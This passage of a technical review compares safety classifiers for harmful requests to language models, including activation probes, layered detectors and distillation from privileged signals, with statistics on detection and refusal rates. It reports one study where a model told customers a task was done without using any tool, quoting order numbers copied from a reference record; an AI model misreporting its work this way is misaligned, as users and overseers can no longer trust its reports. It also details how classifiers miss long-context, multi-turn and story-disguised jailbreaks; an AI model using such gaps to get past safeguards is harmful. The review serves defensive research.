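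In the third system, the first stage used 77% of the computation and sent about 10% of traffic to the second. The new system replaces the first stage with a probe that needs almost no computation. It also sends on only 5.5% of traffic, which roughly halves the second stage's computation. The total therefore falls from 27.8% of the first system's computation to 27.8% × 0.23 × 0.55 = 3.5%. If the first system still added about 24% to the protected model's computation, the new one would add under 1%.

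The evidence on refusals is less favourable to the probe. Cunningham and colleagues contrast their 0.05% refusal rate with the earlier 0.38%, but Sharma and colleagues reported 0.38 percentage points as an increase in refusals. The newer paper's version of the older design refused only 0.073% of requests. The two systems without a probe that read the request and reply together refused less than the new system does. Its 0.05% rate is still low, at one request in 2,000. In the earlier example of a million requests with 100 harmful ones, it would mean 500 refusals, at least 400 of them mistaken.

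The robustness result is too uncertain to attribute to the probe. Testers found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, but at the third system's rate they would have found only 1.7 on average. At the first system's rate they would have averaged 3.7, and would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Testers also spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the new system without finding a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. But participants in the testing programme had also failed to find one for the third system, and outside experts later did.

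### Why the probe and the text classifier work well together

Better evidence for the probe comes from about 7,000 recorded attempts to extract dangerous information. Cunningham and colleagues set each classifier to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats and measured how many attacks succeeded. A probe on Claude Sonnet 4 let through about 1.4% of the attacks. It stopped more than the smaller text classifier and nearly as many as the one based on Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Averaging the probe with the Haiku classifier stopped more attacks than either alone, and more than averaging the two text classifiers. The team chose the weights for averaging on the test data, but equal weights did almost as well.

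As with ReFuse, averaging helps most when the classifiers fail on different attacks. The rank correlation with the Haiku classifier's scores was lower for the probe than for the smaller text classifier. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the probe makes more independent errors, although they measured correlation between scores, not errors. It is also unclear how much of the difference is due to activations, because the probe is linear, reads a model larger than either text classifier, and was trained on different labels.

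A larger text classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4, supplied soft labels for the probe, which makes this a form of distillation. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that hard labels from their data generator worked about equally well. This comparison is close to a label-only control and suggests that the larger classifier's scores added little, though the paper doesn't give the figures. Using more than a quarter of the training data didn't help either, so a linear probe may be too limited to benefit from better labels.

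Changes to the training loss mattered more. Each label describes a whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token as it arrives. Ordinary training would therefore penalise the probe for giving low scores to the harmless beginning of an exchange that later becomes harmful. To avoid this, the team averaged the logits over 16 tokens at a time and weighted the loss at each position *t*:

*weight of t = exp(z_t/τ) / Σₛ exp(z_s/τ)*

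Here *z_t* is the averaged logit and τ, set to 1 in the paper, controls how unequal the weights are. If an exchange had only two positions, with logits of −3 and 2, their weights would be 0.7% and 99.3%. Training therefore mostly ignores the low-scoring parts of a harmful exchange and concentrates on the highest-scoring part of a harmless one, where a false alarm would occur. Averaging and weighting each reduced successful attacks, and combining them worked best.

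### What broke the probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues trained probes to recognise requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Cybersecurity experts labeled the short attack requests and the short harmless questions that resemble them. More harmless examples came from random user traffic and other ordinary prompts, and the team generated synthetic multi-turn conversations. The labels describe the request, not Gemini's reply, and the team didn't train the probes on a larger guard model's scores.

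In the main experiments, the probes were trained only on short inputs and artificial conversations, then tested on inputs of up to about a million tokens and on jailbreaks. All figures in the table are percentages, and lower is better.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Model-written jailbreaks missed |
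|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 | 63.3 | 70.5 | 47.6 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 35.9 | 2.4 | 43.4 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 29.3 | 3.3 | 35.5 |
| MultiMax probe | 15.3 | 0.4 | 7.8 | 30.5 | 5.2 | 44.8 |
| Rolling attention probe | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 26.3 | 2.4 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to judge the request | 8.6 | 6.1 | 0.7 | 13.5 | 8.7 | 20.7 |

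Long inputs caused the worst failures. An attention probe averages token scores using learned weights. This works on short inputs, but in a very long one, many unimportant tokens can together outweigh the few that matter.

The MultiMax probe has several scoring functions and uses the highest-scoring token for each, so unimportant tokens no longer dilute the score. But longer inputs contain more harmless tokens that could score high by mistake. If one token in a million did, an input of 900,000 tokens would contain 0.9 such errors on average. The MultiMax probe flagged 7.8% of long harmless inputs, which is far too many for a filter that screens ordinary traffic.

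The rolling attention probe is a compromise. It takes the weighted average within each run of 10 consecutive tokens, then uses the highest average:

*score = max over t of Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ, with j running from t − 9 to t*

Here *vⱼ* is a token's score and *αⱼ* its weight. One stray token usually can't trigger an alarm, and a short harmful passage still counts fully. This probe did nearly as well on long inputs as the attention probe trained on them, and avoided a 22-fold increase in the resources needed for training.

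Changing the probe's design didn't solve the other problems. The rolling probe missed about a quarter of multi-turn attacks, even though its training included such conversations. It also missed over 40% of jailbreaks in which Gemini 2.5 Pro disguised attacks as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which costs over 10,000 times as much to run as a probe, missed about half as many of each. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

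Developers shouldn't put much weight on small differences between the better probes, because Kramár and colleagues couldn't reliably rank the best designs. An automated search through about 2,500 designs also found one that performed about as well. They trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the run that did best on validation data. This typically lowered the combined error by only 0.003, while changing from the averaged linear probe to the best design lowered it by 0.039. The combined error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so a company that weighs these errors differently might choose another probe. Google has used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini.

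### Reading several layers

Kramár and colleagues read one layer from the middle of the model. Cunningham and colleagues found that using only some of the layers let more attacks through. *LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied the use of many layers in more detail, with a detector named SIREN.

SIREN selects and weights activations much as ForeSight does, but without the clustering. It also averages them over the whole text instead of waiting for a reply's first token.

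Jiao and colleagues built SIREN on four general-purpose models and compared it with released guards fine-tuned from the same models. The scores are F1 averaged over the harmful and harmless classes and over seven test sets, some of which include replies.

| Underlying model | SIREN | Released guard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 85.6 | 81.7 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 85.7 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 86.7 | 83.4 |
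| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 86.3 | 77.0 |

The comparison gives SIREN an advantage because it was trained on the training portions of the seven datasets used in the comparison, while the guards were used as released. About half of SIREN's lead over the two Qwen guards comes from one dataset, OpenAI Moderation, and both Qwen guards beat SIREN on ToxicChat and WildGuard. However, on an unfamiliar test set of models' written reasoning, the larger Llama version of SIREN beat the corresponding guard by 11.2 points on average.

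The evidence that reading several layers helps is stronger. On the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best single-layer probe scored about 79, which is below the released guard, so familiarity with the datasets isn't enough to explain SIREN's result. Using all the layers added about 8 points. Some of that gain could come from replacing a linear classifier with a neural network, but Cunningham and colleagues found that linear probes also improved when they read more layers.

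SIREN also needs few of the available activations. On the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, it scored 84.0 with 571 of 32,706 activations and 85.7 with all of them.

A company could run the 0.6-billion-parameter version of SIREN as a separate filter, even in front of another company's model, because it would compute the small model's activations itself. This would take much more compute than running a probe on activations that already exist, but it wouldn't require access to the protected model's activations.

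### When activations exist only in training

If neither option is possible, developers can try to train a text-only student to predict the information in the activations. The student could learn to match the protected model's hidden states directly, or it could learn to match a probe's scores, which doesn't require the two models to have matching dimensions.

Brown and Russell (2026), in *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes*, tested the second approach on multiple-choice questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. Their method, PROBE-KD, has three steps:

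1. Run a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on each training question and save its last-token activations from all 28 layers, 100,352 numbers in total.
2. Train a probe to predict the correct answer from these activations.
3. Train a student, the 86-million-parameter version of DeBERTa, on a mix of the true answers and the probe's softened scores.

Once deployed, the student receives only the question and the possible answers. Brown and Russell compared PROBE-KD with training identical students on labels alone, on the large model's own answer probabilities, or to match its hidden states. They report that PROBE-KD consistently did best, with the largest gains when training data was scarce. They attribute this to the large model's hidden states containing information that its answers don't reflect. On algebra problems, a probe was right 52% of the time, compared with 45% for the model's own answers.

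A literature search found no study that trains a text-only harmful-request classifier on the activations of a guard or protected model and compares it with a label-only control. LR-Guard, described earlier, comes close, but it is far larger than the small classifiers considered here, and its main results lack that control.

The gain may be smaller on harmful requests. Soft labels are most informative when there are many classes, and a harmfulness filter often has only two. A guard model is also trained to classify harm, so its outputs probably omit less of the information in its activations than a general model's answers to algebra problems do. However, positive examples are scarce, which may increase the gain because PROBE-KD helped most when data was limited.

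The probe's scores could also be less informative if it overfits its training data. The neural version of Brown and Russell's probe has 512 hidden units and over 51 million weights, but one of their training sets has only about 1,100 questions. With that many weights, the probe can nearly memorise the correct answers, and its scores on those questions would then add little information beyond the labels. Developers could avoid this by having the probe score only examples it didn't train on, including unlabeled ones.

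How much a text-only student could gain from a probe also depends on how much the probe detects beyond the wording. According to Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that probes for malicious inputs relied on phrasing and trigger words, and that simple word-counting classifiers performed as well. Imitating such probes would probably teach a student little that it couldn't learn from ordinary labels.

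Tsatsos found a larger difference on XSTest, where harmful and harmless requests contain the same alarming words. Probes on four models had an AUROC of 0.878 to 0.931, compared with 0.728 for the best classifier based on short strings of characters. On OR-Bench, a separate collection of toxic requests and harmless ones that sound harmful, the probes' lead ranged from 0.03 to 0.20. A small language model trained only on labels would presumably capture some of this difference, so it is unknown how much training on activations would add.

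### Reusing a probe after the model changes

A company that updates its protected model may not have to replace its probe. Tsatsos, an independent researcher, trained linear probes on four base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. He then applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its base model: the developer's chat model and a distilled model, which had been trained further on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. Distillation here changes the protected model, not the classifier.

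The table gives results on XSTest. Rotation is the angle between the direction that separates unsafe from safe requests in the base model's activations and the corresponding direction in its successor's.

| Base model | AUROC on base model | Change on distilled model | Rotation | Change on chat model | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | 35° | −0.006 | 34° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | 35° | +0.017 | 24° |
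| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | 31° | +0.027 | 17° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | 31° | +0.006 | 17° |

The probes ranked requests about as well on the successors as on the base models, and the size of the rotation didn't predict the change in ranking performance. On OR-Bench, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053. With only 450 XSTest prompts, small losses remain possible, but the results agreed across four models and two test sets, so a large loss is unlikely for these kinds of successor.

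A rotation of 35° does little damage to a probe. If safe and unsafe requests formed two equal, round clouds of activations, a probe would keep a fraction cos θ of the separation between them after a rotation of θ, or 82% at 35°. On the distilled models, the probes kept more than this, 88% to 98% of the separation that newly trained probes achieved. A linear probe's score changes only when activations move along its weight vector *w*, so part of the rotation was probably in directions that don't affect the score. AUROC also changes little when the classes are already well separated.

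Thresholds were less reliable than rankings. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless but harmful-sounding requests in OR-Bench on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the distilled models. Results also depended on the type of request, as a threshold that caught 90% of unsafe XSTest requests caught only 19% to 34% of toxic OR-Bench requests. A company that keeps its probe after an update should therefore set the threshold again using its own traffic.

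These results cover successors trained from the same base model. A probe normally can't be used on an unrelated model, because the activations may differ in number and meaning. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tries to solve this by converting activations to a form that different model families share. It trains probes on that form to predict Llama Guard 3's verdicts on requests and replies, then tests them on other families.

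## Testing whether the gain comes from the training-time signal

A student trained with a signal can beat another student for reasons unrelated to the signal's content. It may have trained longer, seen more requests, or benefited from copying a teacher that any student could have copied. Four comparisons help rule out these explanations.

| Comparison | Rival explanation it removes |
|---|---|
| An identical student trained on labels alone, with the same data, training time and number of settings tried | The student had a better base model, more data or more tuning |
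| A student whose teacher lacks the signal | Copying any teacher would have helped |
| A student whose teacher gets a shuffled signal | The method's design helped, whatever the signal contained |
| All of these students on attacks, languages and datasets absent from training | The gain exists only on familiar material |

Suppose the label-only control has an F1 of 80, a student whose teacher reads only the request scores 83, and a student whose teacher also reads the reply scores 84. The transfer gain is 4 points, but the reply accounts for at most 1 of them.

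Developers shuffle the signal by pairing each training request with the reply to a different request, then training the teacher and student as before. The Wi-Fi request, for example, might be paired with a soup recipe. The teacher has the same design and number of inputs, but the replies no longer contain useful information about the requests. A stricter version swaps replies only between requests with the same label, so the teacher can still infer the label from the reply, but not details of the particular request. If this student does as well as one trained with the real replies, the signal added little information beyond the label.

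To test a classifier on new material, developers should leave whole attack methods, languages or datasets out of training, because removing only the test requests may leave near-copies in the training data. They also need to check the teacher's training data for the same material. If the teacher was trained on a test dataset, it can improve the classifier's scores on that dataset, which would look like a benefit of the signal. Tests on new material are needed because a classifier can do well on familiar inputs and fail on others. The Gemini probes, for example, caught most short attacks but almost no long ones.

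Studies of request classifiers rarely include more than the first comparison. Na trained the same Llama model with and without rationales, and Guo and colleagues trained a small model without their teacher. Yang and colleagues, who worked on search results, also trained a teacher without the signal.

### Whether the difference is larger than chance

Suppose the label-only control catches 850 of 1,000 harmful requests and the student trained with the signal catches 870, so recall rises from 85% to 87%. If the two classifiers had judged separate sets of 1,000 requests, the standard error of the difference would be

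*√(0.85 × 0.15/1,000 + 0.87 × 0.13/1,000) = 0.0155*

The gain of 0.02 is about 1.3 standard errors. Two equally good classifiers would differ by at least this much about 20% of the time.

But both classifiers judged the same requests, and they mostly agreed:

| | Student catches | Student misses |
|---|---|---|
| Control catches | 830 | 20 |
| Control misses | 40 | 110 |

McNemar's test compares the two classifiers using only the 60 requests on which they disagree, because the others don't help to show which is better. If the classifiers were equally good, each of these 60 requests would be equally likely to favour either one, and the difference between the two counts would have a standard error of √(40 + 20) = 7.7. The actual difference is 20, or about 2.6 standard errors, and a difference at least this large would happen by chance only about 1% of the time.

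The result of the paired test depends on how often the classifiers disagree. With 130 requests newly caught and 110 newly missed, recall would rise by the same two points, but the gain would be only 1.3 standard errors. Researchers therefore need to publish the number of disagreements as well as the two recall figures.

The paired test assumes that the requests are independent. If the 40 newly caught requests are rewordings of five attacks, they are much weaker evidence than 40 separate attacks. The test also compares two particular trained classifiers, so researchers should train each version several times. Both classifiers need thresholds that give the same false-positive rate.

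Testing several signals also makes it more likely that at least one will appear to help by chance. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect. With six signals, the Holm correction requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/6, or 0.0083, the next smallest below 0.05/5, and so on. The p-value in the example is 0.0098, which would pass the 0.05 threshold if developers had tested only one signal but would fail the correction if this were the best of six.

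### A critique of the classic results

*Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information* (Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues, 2024) repeats several experiments that had seemed to show that privileged information helps. Most came from the paper by Lopez-Paz and colleagues that introduced generalized distillation.

| Reported gain | What the critics changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
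| Simulation in which the signal is the distance from the boundary | 2,000 training examples instead of 200 | The student's lead fell from 8 points to 0 |
| Simulation in which the signal is the three relevant features | 5,000 training examples instead of 200 | The student's lead fell from 12 points to 0 |
| Recognising digits in tiny images, with a teacher that sees the full images | More than 50 passes over the data | The lead disappeared |
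| Predicting forces in a robot arm | Zeros in place of the teacher's predictions | The student did best with zeros |
| Learning from unreliable labels with a method called TRAM | Zeros in place of the signal | No change |

The two simulations show a limit on the gain but don't rule it out. In the first, the distilled student reached 95% accuracy with 200 examples, while the label-only student needed 2,000. The theory predicts that the distilled student will need fewer labels, which would help a company with few examples of harmful requests. But the signals in both simulations almost exactly determined each example's distance from the boundary, and Provodin and colleagues point out that developers are unlikely to have such good signals.

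The digit experiment used unequal training budgets. The student and the control each made 50 passes over the data, but the student also needed a teacher that had already made 50 passes.

The robot-arm result is more damaging to the original claim that the student matched its teacher. According to Provodin and colleagues, the code divided the soft labels themselves by the temperature, so raising the temperature pushed the targets towards zero. This apparently helped the student by encouraging small predictions, which can reduce overfitting when data is scarce. Training on a shuffled signal would probably have revealed this, because shuffled targets divided by a large number are also close to zero.

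TRAM uses a network whose shared layers feed two outputs, only one of which also receives the signal. Developers first train the shared layers through the output with the signal, then train the other output on top of them and deploy that one. TRAM learned faster than an ordinary network, but it did equally well when the signal was all zeros, so the benefit came from its design rather than from the signal. With enough training, the ordinary network caught up. In 2014, Serra-Toro, Traver and Pla raised similar doubts about SVM+ by using random numbers as the signal.

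Provodin and colleagues also argue that the gain in Yang and colleagues' linear model comes mainly from unlabeled examples. They calculate that without these examples, distillation is slightly worse than ordinary regression. As explained earlier, the two methods are equivalent in that case, so the small difference comes from a term they leave out.

Finally, they tested both methods on four real datasets. The table gives averages over ten runs, in percent. The first two rows use a rescaled AUROC (twice the AUROC minus one), and the others use accuracy.

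| Task | Labels alone | Distilled student | TRAM | Teacher with the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict purchases | 63.1 | 62.9 | 62.9 | 73.2 |
| Predict heart disease | 61.6 | 61.1 | 61.6 | 67.4 |
| Identify hazardous asteroids | 90.3 | 90.3 | 90.3 | 91.4 |
| Predict smoking or drinking | 69.1 | 69.1 | 66.5 | 73.1 |

Every teacher did better than the label-only model, so the signals were informative, but no student gained from them. This is good evidence that a developer with plenty of labels should expect little from these methods. It is less informative about a developer with a few hundred harmful requests and millions of unlabeled ones, because the datasets were large, with up to about 900,000 examples, and the experiments used no unlabeled data. For two of the tasks, the team just chose some ordinary features to serve as the signal.

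Provodin and colleagues accept that their findings don't rule out transfer. A brief literature search found no published reply to their critique.

### Hints, answers and full solutions

Experiments with language models make it easier to compare signals, because developers can put almost any information into the teacher's prompt. In on-policy self-distillation, the student attempts a problem without the signal. The teacher, a copy of the same model that also sees the signal, then gives next-token probabilities at each point in the attempt, and the student learns to match them.

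In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) used this method on mathematics problems with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Their controls included a teacher with no signal and a teacher given the answer to a different problem (a form of shuffling). The table shows the gain over the untrained model in percentage points.

| What the teacher saw besides the problem | Gain | 95% interval |
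|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.80 | 0.20 to 3.47 |
| The answer to another problem | 1.67 | 0.07 to 3.32 |
| The correct answer | 2.41 | 0.86 to 3.99 |
| A polished solution | 3.10 | 1.54 to 4.73 |
| A full record of the reasoning | 2.38 | 0.91 to 3.86 |

Training without any signal produced over half of the largest gain. The teacher still differed from the student in this case, because it ran in a mode meant for step-by-step reasoning while the student practised answering directly. Using the polished solution as the signal added 1.30 points to the no-signal result, but this difference was not statistically significant after a Holm correction for the six signals tested. In a second model, the full reasoning added 2.0 points halfway through training, but by the end all three students in the comparison were worse than the untrained model.

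In *DOPD*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) found much larger differences between signals. Their teacher had 8 billion parameters and their student 1.7 billion. The table gives the student's scores on two general tests.

| Signal in training | C-Eval | LiveBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.0 | 39.4 |
| Final answer | 59.5 | 36.7 |
| Steps with the working | 63.1 | 38.9 |
| Summarised hints | 65.8 | 43.6 |
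| Steps without the working | 71.3 | 49.8 |

Hints that listed the steps without carrying them out raised the scores by 8.3 and 10.4 points, while giving the final answer instead lowered them by 3.5 and 2.7. Yu and colleagues explain that a student can only memorise an answer, whereas an outline of the steps helps it learn a method.

The gains shrink to 6.1 and 8.9 points against a better baseline, ordinary distillation without a signal, which scored 65.2 and 40.9. GPT-5.4 wrote the hints, so the student may have benefited from that model's knowledge as well as from the form of the hints. The comparison includes no shuffled hints and no error margins. Another table in the paper gives 63.6 and 38.3 for what appears to be the same no-signal version, so differences of about a point mean little.

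Final answers didn't always lower scores, either. When the team repeated the comparison with models that read images, final answers raised scores by 1.4 and 3.2 points over no signal, while labeled boxes around the relevant objects raised them by 4.2 and 7.2.

### When a signal leaks

In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) trained models to use software tools for customer service and trip planning. They turned successful runs of a much larger model into three kinds of signal: the complete tool calls, the tool names alone, and a hint the student model wrote after reading the run.

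Penaloza and colleagues compared the signals on two measures. Utility is how much the signal raises the untrained model's score on the training tasks. Divergence is how far the signal shifts the probabilities of the model's outputs. In their main method, where one model acts as both teacher and student, performance usually fell as divergence rose. When they trained only the student role, tool names alone worked best on the customer-service tasks, even though the complete calls contained more information. In self-distillation, the complete calls often worked best. The best kind of signal therefore depends on the training method, but the researchers caution that these comparisons don't isolate the causes.

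With an 8-billion-parameter model, the best version of their main method completed 44.1% of the trip-planning tasks, compared with 27.5% for ordinary reinforcement learning without the signal. The gain is large, though choosing the best of several versions probably inflates it a little.

The signal also made the model much more likely to use words such as "hint", which refer to something the student won't have. Penalising these words made little difference to final performance. That test covers only explicit references to the signal, but a model can also copy the signal's contents without mentioning it.

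*Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) measured this kind of copying. When models received a list of the correct actions, 71% to 89% of the actions they took appeared word for word in the list. On customer-service tasks, a model that received a record of another agent's reasoning often told the customer the job was done when it had not used any tool. In 116 of 130 such replies, it quoted an order number or price from the record. Copying correct actions raises a signal's measured utility and skipping the task lowers it, but neither change shows how well the signal would train a student.

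One way to limit copying is to use the signal only to decide how much each example counts in training. PG-SFT does this for software agents. In *Balancing Capability Acquisition and Retention in Offline Agent Fine-Tuning*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) show a frozen model the agent's next action and measure how much more probable this makes the agent's recorded words. If a word's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the increase is 0.3 out of a possible 0.5, so the training weight is 0.6. In practice, they calculate one weight for each turn. The student never learns to match the probabilities of the model that saw the action. With one base model, PG-SFT and ordinary fine-tuning both solved 59 of 89 programming tasks, but PG-SFT preserved more of the model's other abilities.

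### Refusals that made models less safe

Distillation can also make students less safe, even when the teacher is safer than they are. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected replies from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages. They trained three smaller chat models to reproduce them, then tested the models on 3,150 other prompts. The table shows the percentage of these prompts that produced an unsafe reply. For o1-mini, it was 3.1%.

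| Student | Before training | After training on all replies | After training on simple refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |

All three scores got worse. The increases for Gemma and Qwen were clear, but repeated runs showed that Llama's 1.4-point increase could be chance. Six of the ten test languages were absent from training, and results in those languages were mixed. In Swahili and Javanese, Llama became slightly safer, while Qwen produced more coherent replies but also more unsafe ones.

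Zhang, Liu and colleagues suspected that "boundary replies", in which o1-mini discusses a sensitive subject carefully instead of simply refusing, made the trained models less safe. A judge model classified about a third of the replies this way. Training only on simple refusals made Llama and Qwen safer than before training, and roughly halved Gemma's unsafe replies compared with training on everything. But this filtering also removed over 40% of the training data. Removing the same number of replies at random would have shown whether the improvement came from excluding boundary replies or from training on less data.

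The harm may also come from fine-tuning in general. All three students lost 4.6 to 7.8 points on a mathematics test, and filtering the replies didn't prevent such losses. The team could have separated the effect of the teacher's replies from that of further training by training the same models to answer every prompt with one fixed refusal. Without such a control, losses are as hard to attribute to the teacher as gains are.

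### Differences between text generators and classifiers

These students write text, so some of their failures, such as quoting an order number or claiming to have finished a task, can't occur in a small request classifier that returns a score. The classifier's equivalent of a final answer is the harmfulness label, which the label-only control already has. A signal that only reveals this label should therefore add nothing on labeled requests, whereas the final answers that Yu and colleagues tested were harmful to training.

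Further training may cause an existing guard model to forget attacks or languages it once handled, so developers should test it again on those older cases. A general-purpose encoder can't forget refusals in this way because it hasn't learned any.

The distinction that Yu and colleagues draw between a teacher's ability and its extra information does apply to classifiers. They measure it by giving the signal to both teacher and student. If the two models assign a token probabilities *q_T* and *q_S*, the remaining gap is

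*|ln q_T − ln q_S|*

A large gap suggests a difference in ability, which training might reduce. If the gap is small, the teacher's advantage over the unaided student comes mostly from the signal. Their method trains the student to copy the teacher most strongly where the gap is large and the teacher is more confident than the student.

Developers of request classifiers could make a similar comparison by training a second small classifier that also reads the reply. Suppose a large guard that reads the request and reply has an F1 of 92, the small classifier that reads both scores 90, and the small classifier that reads only the request scores 80. Of the 12 points between the large guard and the request-only classifier, 10 then come from reading the reply and 2 from size.
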